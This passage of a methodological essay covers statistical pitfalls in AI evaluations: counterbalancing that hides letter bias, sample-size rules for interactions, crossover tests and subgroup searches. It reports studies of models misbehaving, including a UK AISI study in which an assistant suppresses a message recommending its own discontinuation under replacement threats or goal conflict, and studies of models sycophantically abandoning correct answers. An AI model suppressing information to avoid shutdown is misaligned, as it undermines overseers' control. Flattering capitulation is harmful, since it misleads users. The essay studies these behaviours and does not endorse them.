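A person can't do the same task twice as if it were new, but can work under both conditions on different tasks, as the developers in METR's study did.

*AfriSyCo* (2026) combines pairing with varied wording. It tested whether follow-up messages lead a model to abandon a correct answer to a question in an African language. The experiment applied all four combinations of two factors, assertive framing and a request for verification, to the same 1,415 observations, and repeated them in three styles of wording chosen in advance. The paper notes that its margins of error don't cover every other wording someone might use.

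An evaluation should test several wordings, because adding questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only one. Suppose the effect of a change varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the questions contribute a standard error of 2.5 points. With one wording, the total standard error is √(2.5² + 4²), or about 4.7 points. Ten times as many questions would reduce it only to about 4.1 points, while spreading the original questions over five wordings would reduce it to about 3.1.

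Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows by simulation that the usual margins of error can be misleading. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 42% of the time with few items and 7% with many. With more items, the intervals narrowed around a value specific to one prompt, grader and temperature (a setting that controls randomness).

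The best way to spend an evaluation budget depends on the test. For 141 safety prompts, Messing found that disagreement between AI graders about particular items accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for only about 4%, though the wordings were deliberately similar. Using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions would cost 120 times the original and cut the error by only another 3%. An evaluator can therefore use a small pilot to decide whether to pay for more questions, wordings or graders.

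### Balancing that hides a bias

Varying a condition helps reveal a reversal only if the evaluator looks at each setting separately. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) asked nine models to choose between two options in 18 dilemmas about values, answering with only the letter A or B. Models sometimes favour a letter, so Won and colleagues used *counterbalancing*, swapping the labels in half of the 40 responses they collected to each dilemma.

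In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 responses with each labelling. Its choices were therefore completely determined by the label, but averaging makes it look perfectly balanced:

| Share choosing option 1 | Option 1 labelled A | Option 1 labelled B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model that always answers "B" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Won and colleagues scored how firmly a model chose on a scale from 0 (an even split on every dilemma) to 1 (the same option every time). Opus scored 0.34 when they used it through a subscription command-line tool, which an auditor might interpret as weak values. But in 11 of the 18 dilemmas, it mostly gave the same letter under both labellings, even though the letter stood for a different option in each. On the other seven, it scored 0.62. A model with no preference would also repeat its majority letter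 in about a third of the dilemmas by chance, so the evaluator has to compare the count with that figure rather than with zero.

The bias also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. When they used the developer's programming interface, the share of dilemmas in which Opus chose the same letter in both orders fell from 61% to 39%, and its score rose to 0.66. With reasoning enabled, the share fell to 22% while the score stayed about the same. Won and colleagues don't claim that the later scores are the model's true values. They recommend that evaluators keep counterbalancing and report this share beside every score, which requires no extra responses because evaluators have already collected both orders.

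### Checking the manipulation

A null result or an unexpected sign may mean that the manipulation never took effect. In Won and colleagues' reasoning condition, for example, Opus used reasoning on only 127 of 720 prompts (17.6%) even at the maximum setting, compared with 83.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. If turning on the setting raised Opus's accuracy by 2 points overall and had no effect when it didn't reason, the gain on the prompts where it did reason would be about 11 points.

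The main comparison should include every prompt under the setting the evaluator assigned to it, even when the model did not reason. Whether Opus reasoned varied strongly between dilemmas, so keeping only the responses with reasoning would also change the mix of dilemmas. Checking whether the model reasoned still helps explain the result.

### Directions and tests

Before collecting data, the evaluator should write down which groups and doses to compare, how large a gain or loss would matter, and what result would count as a reversal. A harm found in a planned comparison is stronger evidence than one an analyst found after trying many groupings.

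The tests should be two-sided, because a one-sided test for improvement would treat a loss of 30 points the same way as no effect. At the usual 5% threshold, a two-sided test needs an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.64 in the expected direction. For an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, this requires about 27% more observations, a modest increase for a test that can also detect harm.

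### How many observations

Suppose that an evaluator collects N independent answers, divided equally between two groups of questions and between the two conditions. If σ is the standard deviation of a single answer, the standard errors are

$$\text{average effect: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{effect in one group: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N/2}} \qquad \text{difference between groups: } \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

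The difference between the two group effects has twice the standard error of their average, because their sum and difference have the same standard error and the average is half the sum. For right-or-wrong answers with accuracy near 50%, σ is about 0.5. With 1,600 answers, the standard errors are about 2.5 percentage points for the average effect, 3.5 for each group's effect and 5 for the difference.

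Now suppose a change raises accuracy by 10 points in one group and lowers it by 10 in the other. The average effect is zero, but the difference between the groups is 20 points, or four standard errors. The experiment would have about a 98% chance of detecting that difference. Establishing the crossover is harder, because both effects have to be significant, with opposite signs. Each is 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the chance that both are significant is about 65%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,060 answers.

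Gelman is known for the rule that an interaction needs 16 times the sample size of a main effect. The rule assumes that the difference between the groups is half as large as the average effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise bases its recommendations on the expected shape of the interaction. These are the approximate numbers of answers required for an 80% chance of detection:

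| Effects in the two groups | Average effect | Difference | Answers to detect the average | Answers to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12.5 and +7.5 | +10 | 5 | 780 | 12,500 |
| +15 and +5 | +10 | 10 | 780 | 3,100 |
| +20 and 0 | +10 | 20 | 780 | 780 |
| +10 and −10 | 0 | 20 | no number is enough | 780 |

Large crossovers are therefore easier to detect than small differences in effect size. But the last two rows have the same difference, so a test of the difference can't distinguish a change that harms one group from one that has no effect on it.

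Unequal group sizes make the estimated difference less precise. If only 10% of the 1,600 answers came from one of the groups, the standard error of the difference would be 8.3 points instead of 5. An evaluator who suspects that a change harms a small group should include a larger share of that group than occurs naturally, then reweight the results when estimating the average effect.

### A large factorial study

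*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) applied many of these ideas at the UK AI Security Institute. It studied *unsanctioned behaviour*, in which a model acts against human norms or intentions. For example, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive might suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The preregistered study collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments.

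The researchers varied 12 factors. Six were "strategic", such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goals and the company's, and six were not, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant filler in the environment. They tested a sample of the roughly 7.4 million possible combinations, choosing the value of each factor at random and independently of the others. Goal conflict, for instance, therefore didn't tend to appear together with a threat, so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

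The analysis was a Bayesian logistic regression. When it combined several models M and environments E, it had the form

$$\log \frac{P(\text{unsanctioned})}{1 - P(\text{unsanctioned})} = b_{M,E} + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, and each function c gives the contribution of one factor F. "Bayesian" means that the researchers started with a broad range of plausible values for these contributions and updated it with the data.

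The researchers' main precaution was against *circular analysis*. The models almost never misbehaved in the first versions of the environments, so the researchers had to modify them until some did. Suppose they had adjusted a scenario with a threat until a model misbehaved, and then removed the threat. Misbehaviour would probably have fallen even if the threat had no effect, because they had tuned the scenario with the threat in place. To avoid this, they tested each modification on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and kept those that raised the average rate of misbehaviour.

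This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The random draws favoured conditions that the researchers expected to cause misbehaviour, with goal conflict in 75% of samples, so the modifications may have fit those conditions better. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias the estimates towards less misbehaviour in the rarer conditions, though they consider the bias minor. Because this bias is in the expected direction, it could also hide a reversal.

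A more important limitation for finding reversals is that the regression lets only the baseline b differ between models and environments, and assumes each factor has the same effect in all of them. If a factor doubled the odds of misbehaviour in half of the models and halved them in the other half, the combined estimate of its effect could be close to zero.

When Järviniemi and colleagues fitted each model separately, they found that more filler raised unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's, had almost no effect in Google's, and gave mixed results in OpenAI's. The effect had seemed to follow a trend when they grouped models by capability, but all three Meta models were in the least capable group, and seven of the 12 models in the two most capable groups were from Anthropic. They conclude that the effect varies by model family rather than by capability.

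A fit to one model's data still averages over environments, so the researchers also fitted each of the 253 model-environment pairs separately. Where goal instructions or goal conflicts had a significant effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. The signs were less consistent for threats and for claims about whether the model's reasoning was private, and less consistent still for human oversight and for whether the action would succeed. Some of the unexpected signs may be real crossovers, but others are probably due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. They also don't know whether the models believed what the scenario implied about whether the action would succeed.

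The number of samples makes the evidence look more extensive than it is. GPT-5 never misbehaved in 10 of the 11 environments, so its results depend almost entirely on the remaining one. The environments are also variations on only six scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues considered a statistical model in which a factor's effect could vary between environments, but judged that it would need many more environments than they had.

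The researchers barely examined interactions between the factors. They ran an exploratory test of whether three other factors changed the effect of an action's chance of success, and found nothing significant. They stopped there partly because they expected many interactions to average out across models and environments, but averaging also hides crossovers. The sampling also made interactions hard to test. Only 11% of samples had no goal instruction and only 15% had an action that would fail, so both conditions occurred in about 41 of the roughly 2,500 samples from an average pair of model and environment. Drawing both factors evenly would have given about 620, but left fewer samples in the conditions where the researchers expected misbehaviour.

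## How can a real reversal be told from noise?

An evaluation can show gains on some questions and losses on others even when a change has the same effect on all of them. Suppose an evaluator estimates how much a new prompt changes accuracy on each of many questions. If the true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 4, the prompt lowers accuracy on about 31% of the questions. If the true effect is 2 points on every question but each estimate has a standard error of 4, about 31% of the estimates will also be negative. Keeping the old prompt for some questions could improve results in the first case, but would only lose part of the gain in the second.

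### Repeating the measurement

Running the model more times on each question reduces the sampling error but leaves the real variation unchanged. Four times as many runs halve the standard error. These are the expected shares of negative estimates in the two cases, now with sampling error in both:

| Runs per question | Standard error | Every true effect is +2 | True effects vary (mean 2, standard deviation 4) |
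|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 4 | 31% | 36% |
| 4 times as many | 2 | 16% | 33% |
| 16 times as many | 1 | 2% | 31% |

Repeating the run even once helps distinguish real losses from noise. If the losses are noise, a question with a negative estimate in the first run is no more likely than any other to have one in the second. If they are real, the same questions will tend to have negative estimates in both runs.

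Repetition only reveals errors that vary between runs. A model that always picks its most probable next word will usually give the same answer every time, but that answer may depend on technical details such as numerical precision. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, ran the same model on the same prompts at three levels of precision. Each of the two lower levels changed the grader's verdict on 10% to 12% of the conversations, compared with the highest. Repeating the test at one precision would not reveal these changes.

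### Shrinking extreme estimates

A *hierarchical model* estimates the real variation and the individual effects together. It treats the estimate $y_i$ for question i as a true effect $\theta_i$ plus sampling error, and the true effects as draws from a common distribution:

$$y_i \sim N(\theta_i, s_i^2) \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

where $s_i$ is the standard error, μ is the average effect and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. The two variances add up, so the evaluator can estimate τ by subtraction. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 and each has a standard error of 4, then τ² is about 25 − 16 = 9, and τ is 3.

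The model then pulls each estimate towards the average:

$$\hat{\theta}_i = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}\,(y_i - \mu)$$

With an average effect of 2, an estimate of −8 shrinks to 2 + 0.36 × (−10) = −1.6. On its own, −8 is two standard errors below zero and would count as a significant loss, but under the model the prompt still has about a 25% chance of helping on that question.

Counting the negative estimates gives the wrong share of reversals, whether the estimates are raw or shrunken. In this example, the true share is 25%, but 34% of the raw estimates would be negative because they are too spread out, and 13% of the shrunken ones would be negative because they are too close together. It is better to calculate the share from the fitted distribution, using μ and τ.

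Assuming that effects follow a bell curve can hide a real reversal. If a change badly hurts a small cluster of questions and slightly helps the rest, the model will pull the cluster's estimated effect towards that of the majority. An evaluator who suspects such a cluster can give it its own average in the model.

The spread is also hard to estimate from only a few groups. In *AfriSyCo*, models were more likely to choose a wrong answer after a confident claim that it was correct than after a tentative suggestion. The effect was 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points in the three styles of wording, averaging 30.4. The 95% interval is 28.4 to 32.3 if it accounts only for the choice of questions, but 20.7 to 42.0 if it also accounts for the choice of styles. Although all three effects are positive, they are far enough apart to leave about a 7% chance that a new style would have a negative effect, assuming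 the effects of different styles follow a bell curve.

### Significant results with the wrong sign

A *Type S error* is a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign. It is most common when the true effect is small compared with the standard error. For a true effect of +2 points:

| Standard error | Chance of a significant result | Significant results with the wrong sign | Smallest significant estimate |
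|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6% | 24% | 15.7 points |
| 4 | 8% | 9% | 7.8 points |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 3.9 points |

The last column shows a related problem. With a standard error of 4, an estimate has to be almost four times the true effect to be significant, so every significant result overstates the effect. If an evaluator tested 1,000 questions at this precision, about seven would show a significant loss even though the change helped on all of them.

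The choice of labelling model can also produce a wrong sign, as in the study of Russian state television. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined research that uses a language model to label texts and then compares groups, for instance to test whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. They used 18 models and several prompts to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting labels.

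In 68.3% of the cases with a true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant difference in the wrong direction, so an analyst could have obtained that result by choosing that combination. Most of the other combinations may have been right, but some later papers misquote the figure as the share of effects that reverse. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of a significant result with the wrong sign, an analyst who tried 22 of them would find at least one such result in about 68% of cases.

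The more relevant figure for an honest researcher is how often a reasonable combination leads to any wrong conclusion, which was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. The most common error was missing a real effect. Error rates were highest for results close to the significance threshold, where they approached 70%. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in error risk, so careful wording offers little protection.

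An evaluator who uses a language model as a grader has the same problem. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tested. They also found that using 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. A small set of human labels is therefore a useful check on a surprising reversal, though it may be too small to detect a modest effect.

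### Testing for a crossover

In 1985, the statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for crossover interactions in clinical trials. It works as follows:

1. Divide each group's estimated effect by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the groups with positive estimates, and separately for those with negative estimates.
3. Compare the smaller of the two sums with a critical value. At the 5% level, this is 2.71 for two groups, 4.23 for three and 5.43 for four.

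With two groups, the test requires one estimate to be more than 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other more than 1.645 below it, since 1.645 is the square root of the test's threshold of 2.71. This is less strict than the usual 1.96. A false alarm is most likely when the change greatly helps one group and has no effect on the other. In that case, the second group's estimate falls more than 1.645 standard errors below zero by chance 5% of the time.

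Suppose the estimated effects are +10 and −10 points, each with a standard error of 3.5. Each square is (10/3.5)² = 8.2, so the smaller sum is also 8.2. This is well above 2.71, and the p-value is about 0.002. In the earlier example with 1,600 answers, the chance of detecting a crossover of this size is about 78% with the Gail–Simon test, compared with about 65% when both effects have to pass a two-sided test.

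Four of the possible reversals described earlier give these results, with each effect in standard errors:

| Comparison | Positive effect | Negative effect | Smaller square | Above 2.71? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business adviser in Kenya, stronger and weaker businesses | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Developers' time with AI, early and late 2025 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | No |
| Adviser that sometimes abstains, self-rated experts and others | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | No |
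| Safety instruction, Japanese and English | 2.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | Yes |

The Kenyan trial's crossover passes only under the less strict threshold, because the gain for the stronger businesses was not significant in a two-sided test. The safety instruction also passes, but the test does not account for the exploratory search that produced the Japanese result.

The results for the developers and the abstaining adviser are evidence that the effects differ, but not that they have opposite signs. In *AfriSyCo*, the confident claim raised the model's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 20.5 points when the message included no request to verify the answer and by 40.2 points when it included one. The 19.7-point difference is highly significant, but both effects are clearly positive.

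*Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026), a study of how language models support caregivers, makes the same distinction. It tested whether the effect of giving a model a role, such as coach, differed between three models. Because a significant difference could mean that the effect differed only in size, the study also counted the models in which each effect was significant in the same direction. For example, the coaching role led to longer sentences in all three models.

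The Gail–Simon test assumes that the groups' estimates are independent, which may not hold if the same questions appear in each group in different languages. It also has less power when only one of many groups is harmed, since the critical value rises with the number of groups. For that case, Piantadosi and Gail proposed a test in 1993 that uses only the highest and lowest standardised effects.

### Changing the scale

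For a yes/no outcome, effects that differ in size when measured in probability can be equal on another scale. Suppose a change raises accuracy from 50% to 66.7% on hard questions and from 90% to 94.7% on easy ones. The gains are 16.7 and 4.7 points, but the odds of a right answer double in both groups, from 1 to 2 and from 9 to 18. A logistic regression, which uses the logarithm of the odds, would show no interaction.

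A crossover doesn't depend on the scale. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% in one group and falls from 90% to 80% in another, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5 in the first and fall from 9 to 4 in the second. Both directions also stay the same on any other scale where higher probabilities have higher values.

For other outcomes, such as income or the time a task takes, the sign of an average effect can depend on whether the analyst takes logarithms before averaging. Suppose two businesses would each earn 50 without an AI adviser, but 10 and 100 with it. Their average income rises from 50 to 55, but the average of its logarithm falls, because the geometric mean drops from 50 to about 32. Analysts should choose the scale that fits their question before they begin the analysis.

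### Testing for an inverted U

An inverted U also requires two opposite signs, one for the rise and one for the fall. Researchers often fit a quadratic curve,

$$y = b_0 + b_1 x + b_2 x^2$$

and treat a significant negative $b_2$ as proof. But $b_2$ measures only how the curve bends, and a curve that rises and then levels off bends the same way. Take these invented scores, which never fall:

| Reasoning tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
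|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 68% | 72% | 73% | 73.5% |

The best-fitting quadratic peaks just below 4,000 tokens. It falls by about 3 points between 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, but the measured accuracy rises by half a point over that range.

Lind and Mehlum proposed a stricter test in 2010. It requires the slope of the fitted curve to be significantly positive at the lowest tested dose and significantly negative at the highest, which rules out curves whose peak lies beyond the data. But the test still relies on the quadratic shape. In the example, the fitted slope is about +16 points per 1,000 tokens at the lowest dose and −6 at the highest, so with enough data the test would wrongly indicate a decline.

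Simonsohn made this objection to quadratic tests in 2018 and proposed the *two-lines test*. It fits one straight line to the low doses and another to the high doses, and finds a reversal only if both slopes are significant and have opposite signs. In the example, both lines rise wherever the analyst splits the data, so the test correctly finds no inverted U. Simonsohn chooses the split by fitting a flexible curve to find the likely peak, then moving the split to give more data to the line with the weaker evidence.

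The two-lines test also has weaknesses. It chooses the split from the same data it tests, so the evidence for its accuracy comes from simulations, which can't cover every kind of curve. Each straight line also averages the slope over its whole side of the split. If a system's accuracy falls after the peak and then recovers, the second line may be flat, and the test will miss a real decline.

An evaluator who controls the dose can often test for a reversal without fitting a curve, by finding the best dose on one set of questions and then using new questions to test whether that dose beats both the lowest and the highest. In Zhou and colleagues' results on GPQA Diamond, the rise is clear, but if 10% of the 198 answers changed between right and wrong after the peak, the 2.5-point fall is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

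### Searching many subgroups

The more groups an analyst examines, the more apparent reversals will turn up by chance. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) had language models rate 10,000 invented Indian personas on 82 questionnaire items. They tested 738 pairs of identities, such as transgender and queer, for interactions, where the pair's combined effect on the ratings differs from the sum of the two separate effects. An interaction is not necessarily a crossover. If there were no interactions, a 5% threshold for each pair would still produce about 37 false alarms.

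Many audits make this worse with a faulty comparison. They flag a pair of identities if its ratings are further from a reference than either identity's ratings alone. If a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, a Muslim woman would be √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference even if the two effects simply added. To test such a result, auditors often shuffle the identities among the personas. But shuffling also removes the separate effects of each identity, so those effects alone can make a pair look unusual. On synthetic data with no interactions, this method flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset.

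Rahul and colleagues instead compare each pair's combined effect with the sum of its separate effects. They create 2,000 randomised datasets by keeping the separate effects and randomly reversing the sign of what those effects leave unexplained. For each dataset, they find the largest standardised deviation from the sum among all pairs. The test flags a pair in the original data only if its own deviation is larger than 95% of these values. It produced 0.09 false flags per dataset.

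The method does less well when the answers are whole numbers, because rounding creates interactions. If the baseline rating is 3.0 and each of two identities adds 0.3, either one alone gives 3.3, which rounds to 3, while both together give 3.6, which rounds to 4, so the identities seem to matter only in combination. With rounded answers, the method flagged at least one false pair in 20% of datasets.

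On the real ratings, it flagged about 3% of the pairs in each open model. Only about half of those pairs were flagged again in a fresh sample of 5,000 personas. Some of the others may still be real, because the fresh sample was half the size of the first and so less able to detect them. The interaction between transgender and queer appeared again in all five retested models.

Choosing the groups after seeing the results can produce an apparent crossover when there is no real effect. Suppose a change has no effect in any of 16 languages, and an analyst puts the eight languages with positive estimates in one group and the eight with negative estimates in the other. The average effects in the two groups will typically be about 2.3 standard errors above and below zero. The smaller of the two squared values, about 5.1, would be large enough for a statistically significant crossover under the Gail–Simon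 test.

Fukui's grouping of 16 languages has this weakness. According to *Alignment Backfire* (2026), Fukui preregistered the second-stage hypotheses after the first stage had sorted the languages. That is the right order, but the second stage ran only intermediate conditions, so any comparison with 0% or 100% of agents instructed reused the runs that had defined the groups. New runs at 0% and 100% would have provided a clean test.

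### Testing a claimed reversal again

Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether a reversal from their own earlier work would survive a change of wording. They asked models factual questions and then objected to the correct answers. The objection was either plain ("Are you certain about that?") or emotional, with the user expressing distress or disappointment. In the earlier study, which used one sentence of each type, emotional objections were more effective on a Llama model and plain ones on a Qwen model. The new study used five wordings of each type and preregistered tests on four models. The table counts the questions on which only one type of objection led the model to a wrong answer:

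| Model | Only the emotional objection | Only the plain objection | Ratio | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 15 | 37 | 0.41 | 0.013 |
| Qwen-7B | 15 | 49 | 0.31 | 0.0001 |
| Llama-1B | 30 | 35 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Llama-8B | 45 | 19 | 2.37 | 0.006 |

The crossover holds between the two larger models. On a logarithmic scale, their effects are about 4.0 and 3.2 standard errors from zero in opposite directions. But the effect disappeared in Llama-1B, where the earlier study had found its largest effect, a ratio of 4.0. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the earlier result came from the particular sentences used. The evidence for a general difference between the two families is weaker than it looks in the table, because only one Llama model shows a significant effect.

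The direction of the effect can also depend on what counts as giving in. For Qwen-1.5B, the ratio of 0.41 includes only switches to a wrong answer. Including cases where the model stopped giving any answer raises the ratio to 1.47, which is above 1 but not significant (p = 0.079). In many of these cases, the model replied to the objection itself. For example, when the user said that the model's friends disagreed, the model might reply that it had no friends.

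For a larger model, Qwen-14B, Aamir and Bin Adil report overall rates for the two types of objection that differ by less than a point (19.5% and 18.8%). They call these rates misleading because the question-by-question comparison shows a strong effect. In that comparison, only the plain objection worked on 33 of the 339 questions, and only the emotional one worked on 10. If the overall rates covered the same questions and the same outcome, they would differ by 23/339, or 6.8 points. The overall rates probably also include non-answers, in which case the disagreement comes from how the outcome is defined rather than from averaging.

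A benchmark's template can also reverse a result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that moving one instruction from the objection to the original question reversed the measured difference between two models.

Reversals that later disappear often come from small pilots. In a 50-question pilot for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the earlier study of objections, a model abandoned its answer in 5 of the 24 conversations where the user cited other people's opinions, but in none of the 72 others (p < 0.001). With more data, it did so in only 9 of 636 conversations, and the user had cited other people's opinions in two of those nine. The study attributes the pilot result to noise. But if the true rate is about 1%, five cases in 24 would be extremely unlikely, so a change in the questions or the grading may have contributed.

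Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, asked models to choose between two sources that disagreed. In a pilot with 50 scenarios, the effect of the evidence's quality depended strongly on whether the reports were independent of each other. The full study used 300 new scenarios and six Qwen models, and found no significant interaction in any of the five models it could test. For Qwen3.5-27B, the estimated interaction was −1.3 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 1.2. That interval is narrow enough to rule out a large interaction in that model, which a non-significant result alone would not do.

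The same study contains a reversal that did hold up. Models often favoured a report because of its position in the prompt, and the preferred position differed between two sizes of Qwen3.5. Positive numbers mean that a model was more likely to choose an answer when the report supporting it came first:

| Scenarios | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tightly controlled | +20.8 points | −43.7 points |
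| 120 with different structures | +12.5 points | −43.8 points |
| 80 in more natural language | +6.9 points | −31.9 points |

The signs are the same in all three sets, although the smaller model's preference weakens. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt. This reduced the influence of position by 35.2 points in the larger model and increased it by 9.7 points in the smaller one. Both changes remained significant after correcting for all 48 planned comparisons. Adding irrelevant text also made position matter much less in the larger model and more in the smaller one, so the restatement itself may not be the main cause.

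A repeat can also fail to reach significance without contradicting the original result. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) used two versions of the same test to examine whether training changes the benefit of reasoning. It found a stable negative interaction on one version. On the other, it estimated the interaction at −3.4 points, with an interval from −6.8 to +0.1, and reported that the interaction did not replicate. But the second estimate is also negative, and its interval barely includes zero. An evaluator should test the difference between the two results to see whether they conflict, because one can be significant and the other not even when the underlying effects are identical.

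## How should one decide when an AI system helps some and harms others?

The business adviser tested in Kenya may have raised the performance of stronger businesses by about 15%, while lowering that of weaker ones by nearly 10%. Whether to offer such an adviser to everyone depends partly on how many users belong to each group. If s is the share of users who belong to the group that gains, g is that group's gain and l is the other group's loss, then

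$$\text{average effect} = s\,g - (1-s)\,l$$

which is positive only if s is greater than l/(g + l). With a gain of 15% and a loss of 10%, the break-even share is 10/25, or 40%.

### The break-even mix

The trial divided its businesses at the median, so these figures imply an average gain of about 2.5%. A lender whose clients are 20% strong businesses and 80% weak ones should instead expect an average loss of 5%.

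The break-even share is only as reliable as the two estimates behind it. In the trial, the interval for the stronger businesses' gain ran from just below zero to twice the estimate. If the true gain were 30%, the average would be positive even if only 25% of the businesses were strong. If the gain were zero, the average could not be positive for any mix that included weak businesses.

The answer also depends on whether the decision-maker cares about total earnings or the average percentage change. Suppose a strong business earns 300 and a weak one earns 100, so that the strong one gains 45 (15%) and the weak one loses 10 (10%). Total earnings then rise if more than 18% of the businesses are strong, but the average percentage change is negative until that share reaches 40%. A tax authority might care about the total, while a charity that works with poor households would care more about the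 percentages.

### Matching the results to the users

An evaluator who knows the expected mix of users can reweight each group's effect by its share of future users instead of its share of the test. This works only if the groups capture the relevant differences between the people tested and the people who will use the system. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) points out that reweighting can't correct for differences that the recorded characteristics don't explain. For example, weak businesses that volunteer for a trial may have more ambitious owners than other weak businesses.

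If the mix of users is unknown, the evaluator can compare the plausible range for the share of strong businesses with the break-even share. An organisation that expects 45% to 70% of its users to be strong businesses doesn't need a more precise figure, because the average effect is positive throughout that range. One that expects 30% to 60% should find out more about its users before it decides.

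The mix of users can also shift after launch, sometimes because of the system's own effects. If half of the weak businesses stop using the adviser, the share of strong businesses rises from 50% to 67%, and the average effect among the remaining users rises from 2.5% to 6.7%. The provider would see an improvement even though the adviser had not changed. To detect this, the provider would have to track each group separately and count the users who leave. Methods for doing this are still unsettled. A NIST (2026) report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review, describes repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

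Some buyers may not be allowed to measure the effect on their own users. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that almost signed an AI platform licence prohibiting any "test or review" of the platform. US federal agencies have more protection, since a 2025 memorandum requires them to ensure that their contracts don't prevent them from testing AI tools in public-facing or high-stakes settings.

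### The share of people harmed

If a system raises a success rate from 60% to 65%, it may have helped 5% of people and harmed nobody, or helped 40% and harmed 35%. A trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because it shows what happened to each person either with the AI or without it, but never both. Kallus calculates how much it can show. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, then

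$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{share harmed} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1)$$

A person is harmed if they would succeed without AI but fail with it. The share harmed therefore can't be larger than either the share who succeed without AI or the share who fail with it. If the success rate is lower with AI, the share harmed must be at least as large as the drop.

Results for separate groups can narrow this range. In this invented example, two equal groups have the same combined success rates as before:

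| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 80% | 0% to 20% |
| Group B | 70% | 50% | 20% to 50% |
| Both, using the group results | 60% | 65% | 10% to 35% |
| Both, using only the totals | 60% | 65% | 0% to 35% |

The group results prove that the AI harms at least 10% of people, which the totals could not. Other groupings also lower the upper limit. If one group went from 30% to 50% and the other from 90% to 80%, the totals would be the same, but the share of people harmed would be between 5% and 25%. Kallus proves that no analysis of the same data can narrow these limits without further assumptions. A larger trial would estimate the limits more precisely but would not bring them closer together.

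Kallus applied the method to an experiment with unemployed people in France. Replacing privately run job counselling with a public service slightly raised the average rate of re-employment within six months. The lower limit on the share harmed was zero without information about the participants, but above zero with it, even after allowing for sampling error. The change must therefore have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work. No one can identify those people from the data, though Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average effect is negative.

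Further assumptions can sometimes give an exact figure for how often a system does harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers and require a choice from it. Such a system can make experts more accurate on average, but it harms them when they would have been right alone and the shortlist omits the right answer. These are the only cases of harm if shortening a list never makes an expert do worse as long as the right answer stays on it. A developer can then count them before anyone uses the system, using decisions that experts made alone. For example, if experts are right alone in 80% of cases and the shortlist omits the right answer in 5% of those, the system would harm 4% of decisions. However, no experiment can verify the assumption,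 and a weaker version that an experiment can check gives only a range.

Models are easier to study than people because an evaluator can give a model the same question with and without a change and count the negative flips directly. The evaluator can repeat the runs to separate real flips from chance. But if a developer publishes only the two total scores, readers face the same uncertainty about flips as they do with people.

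### Decision rules

These are the success rates in the invented example under three policies:

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Average | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for nobody | 50% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| AI for everyone | 80% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| AI for group A only | 80% | 70% | 75% | 70% |

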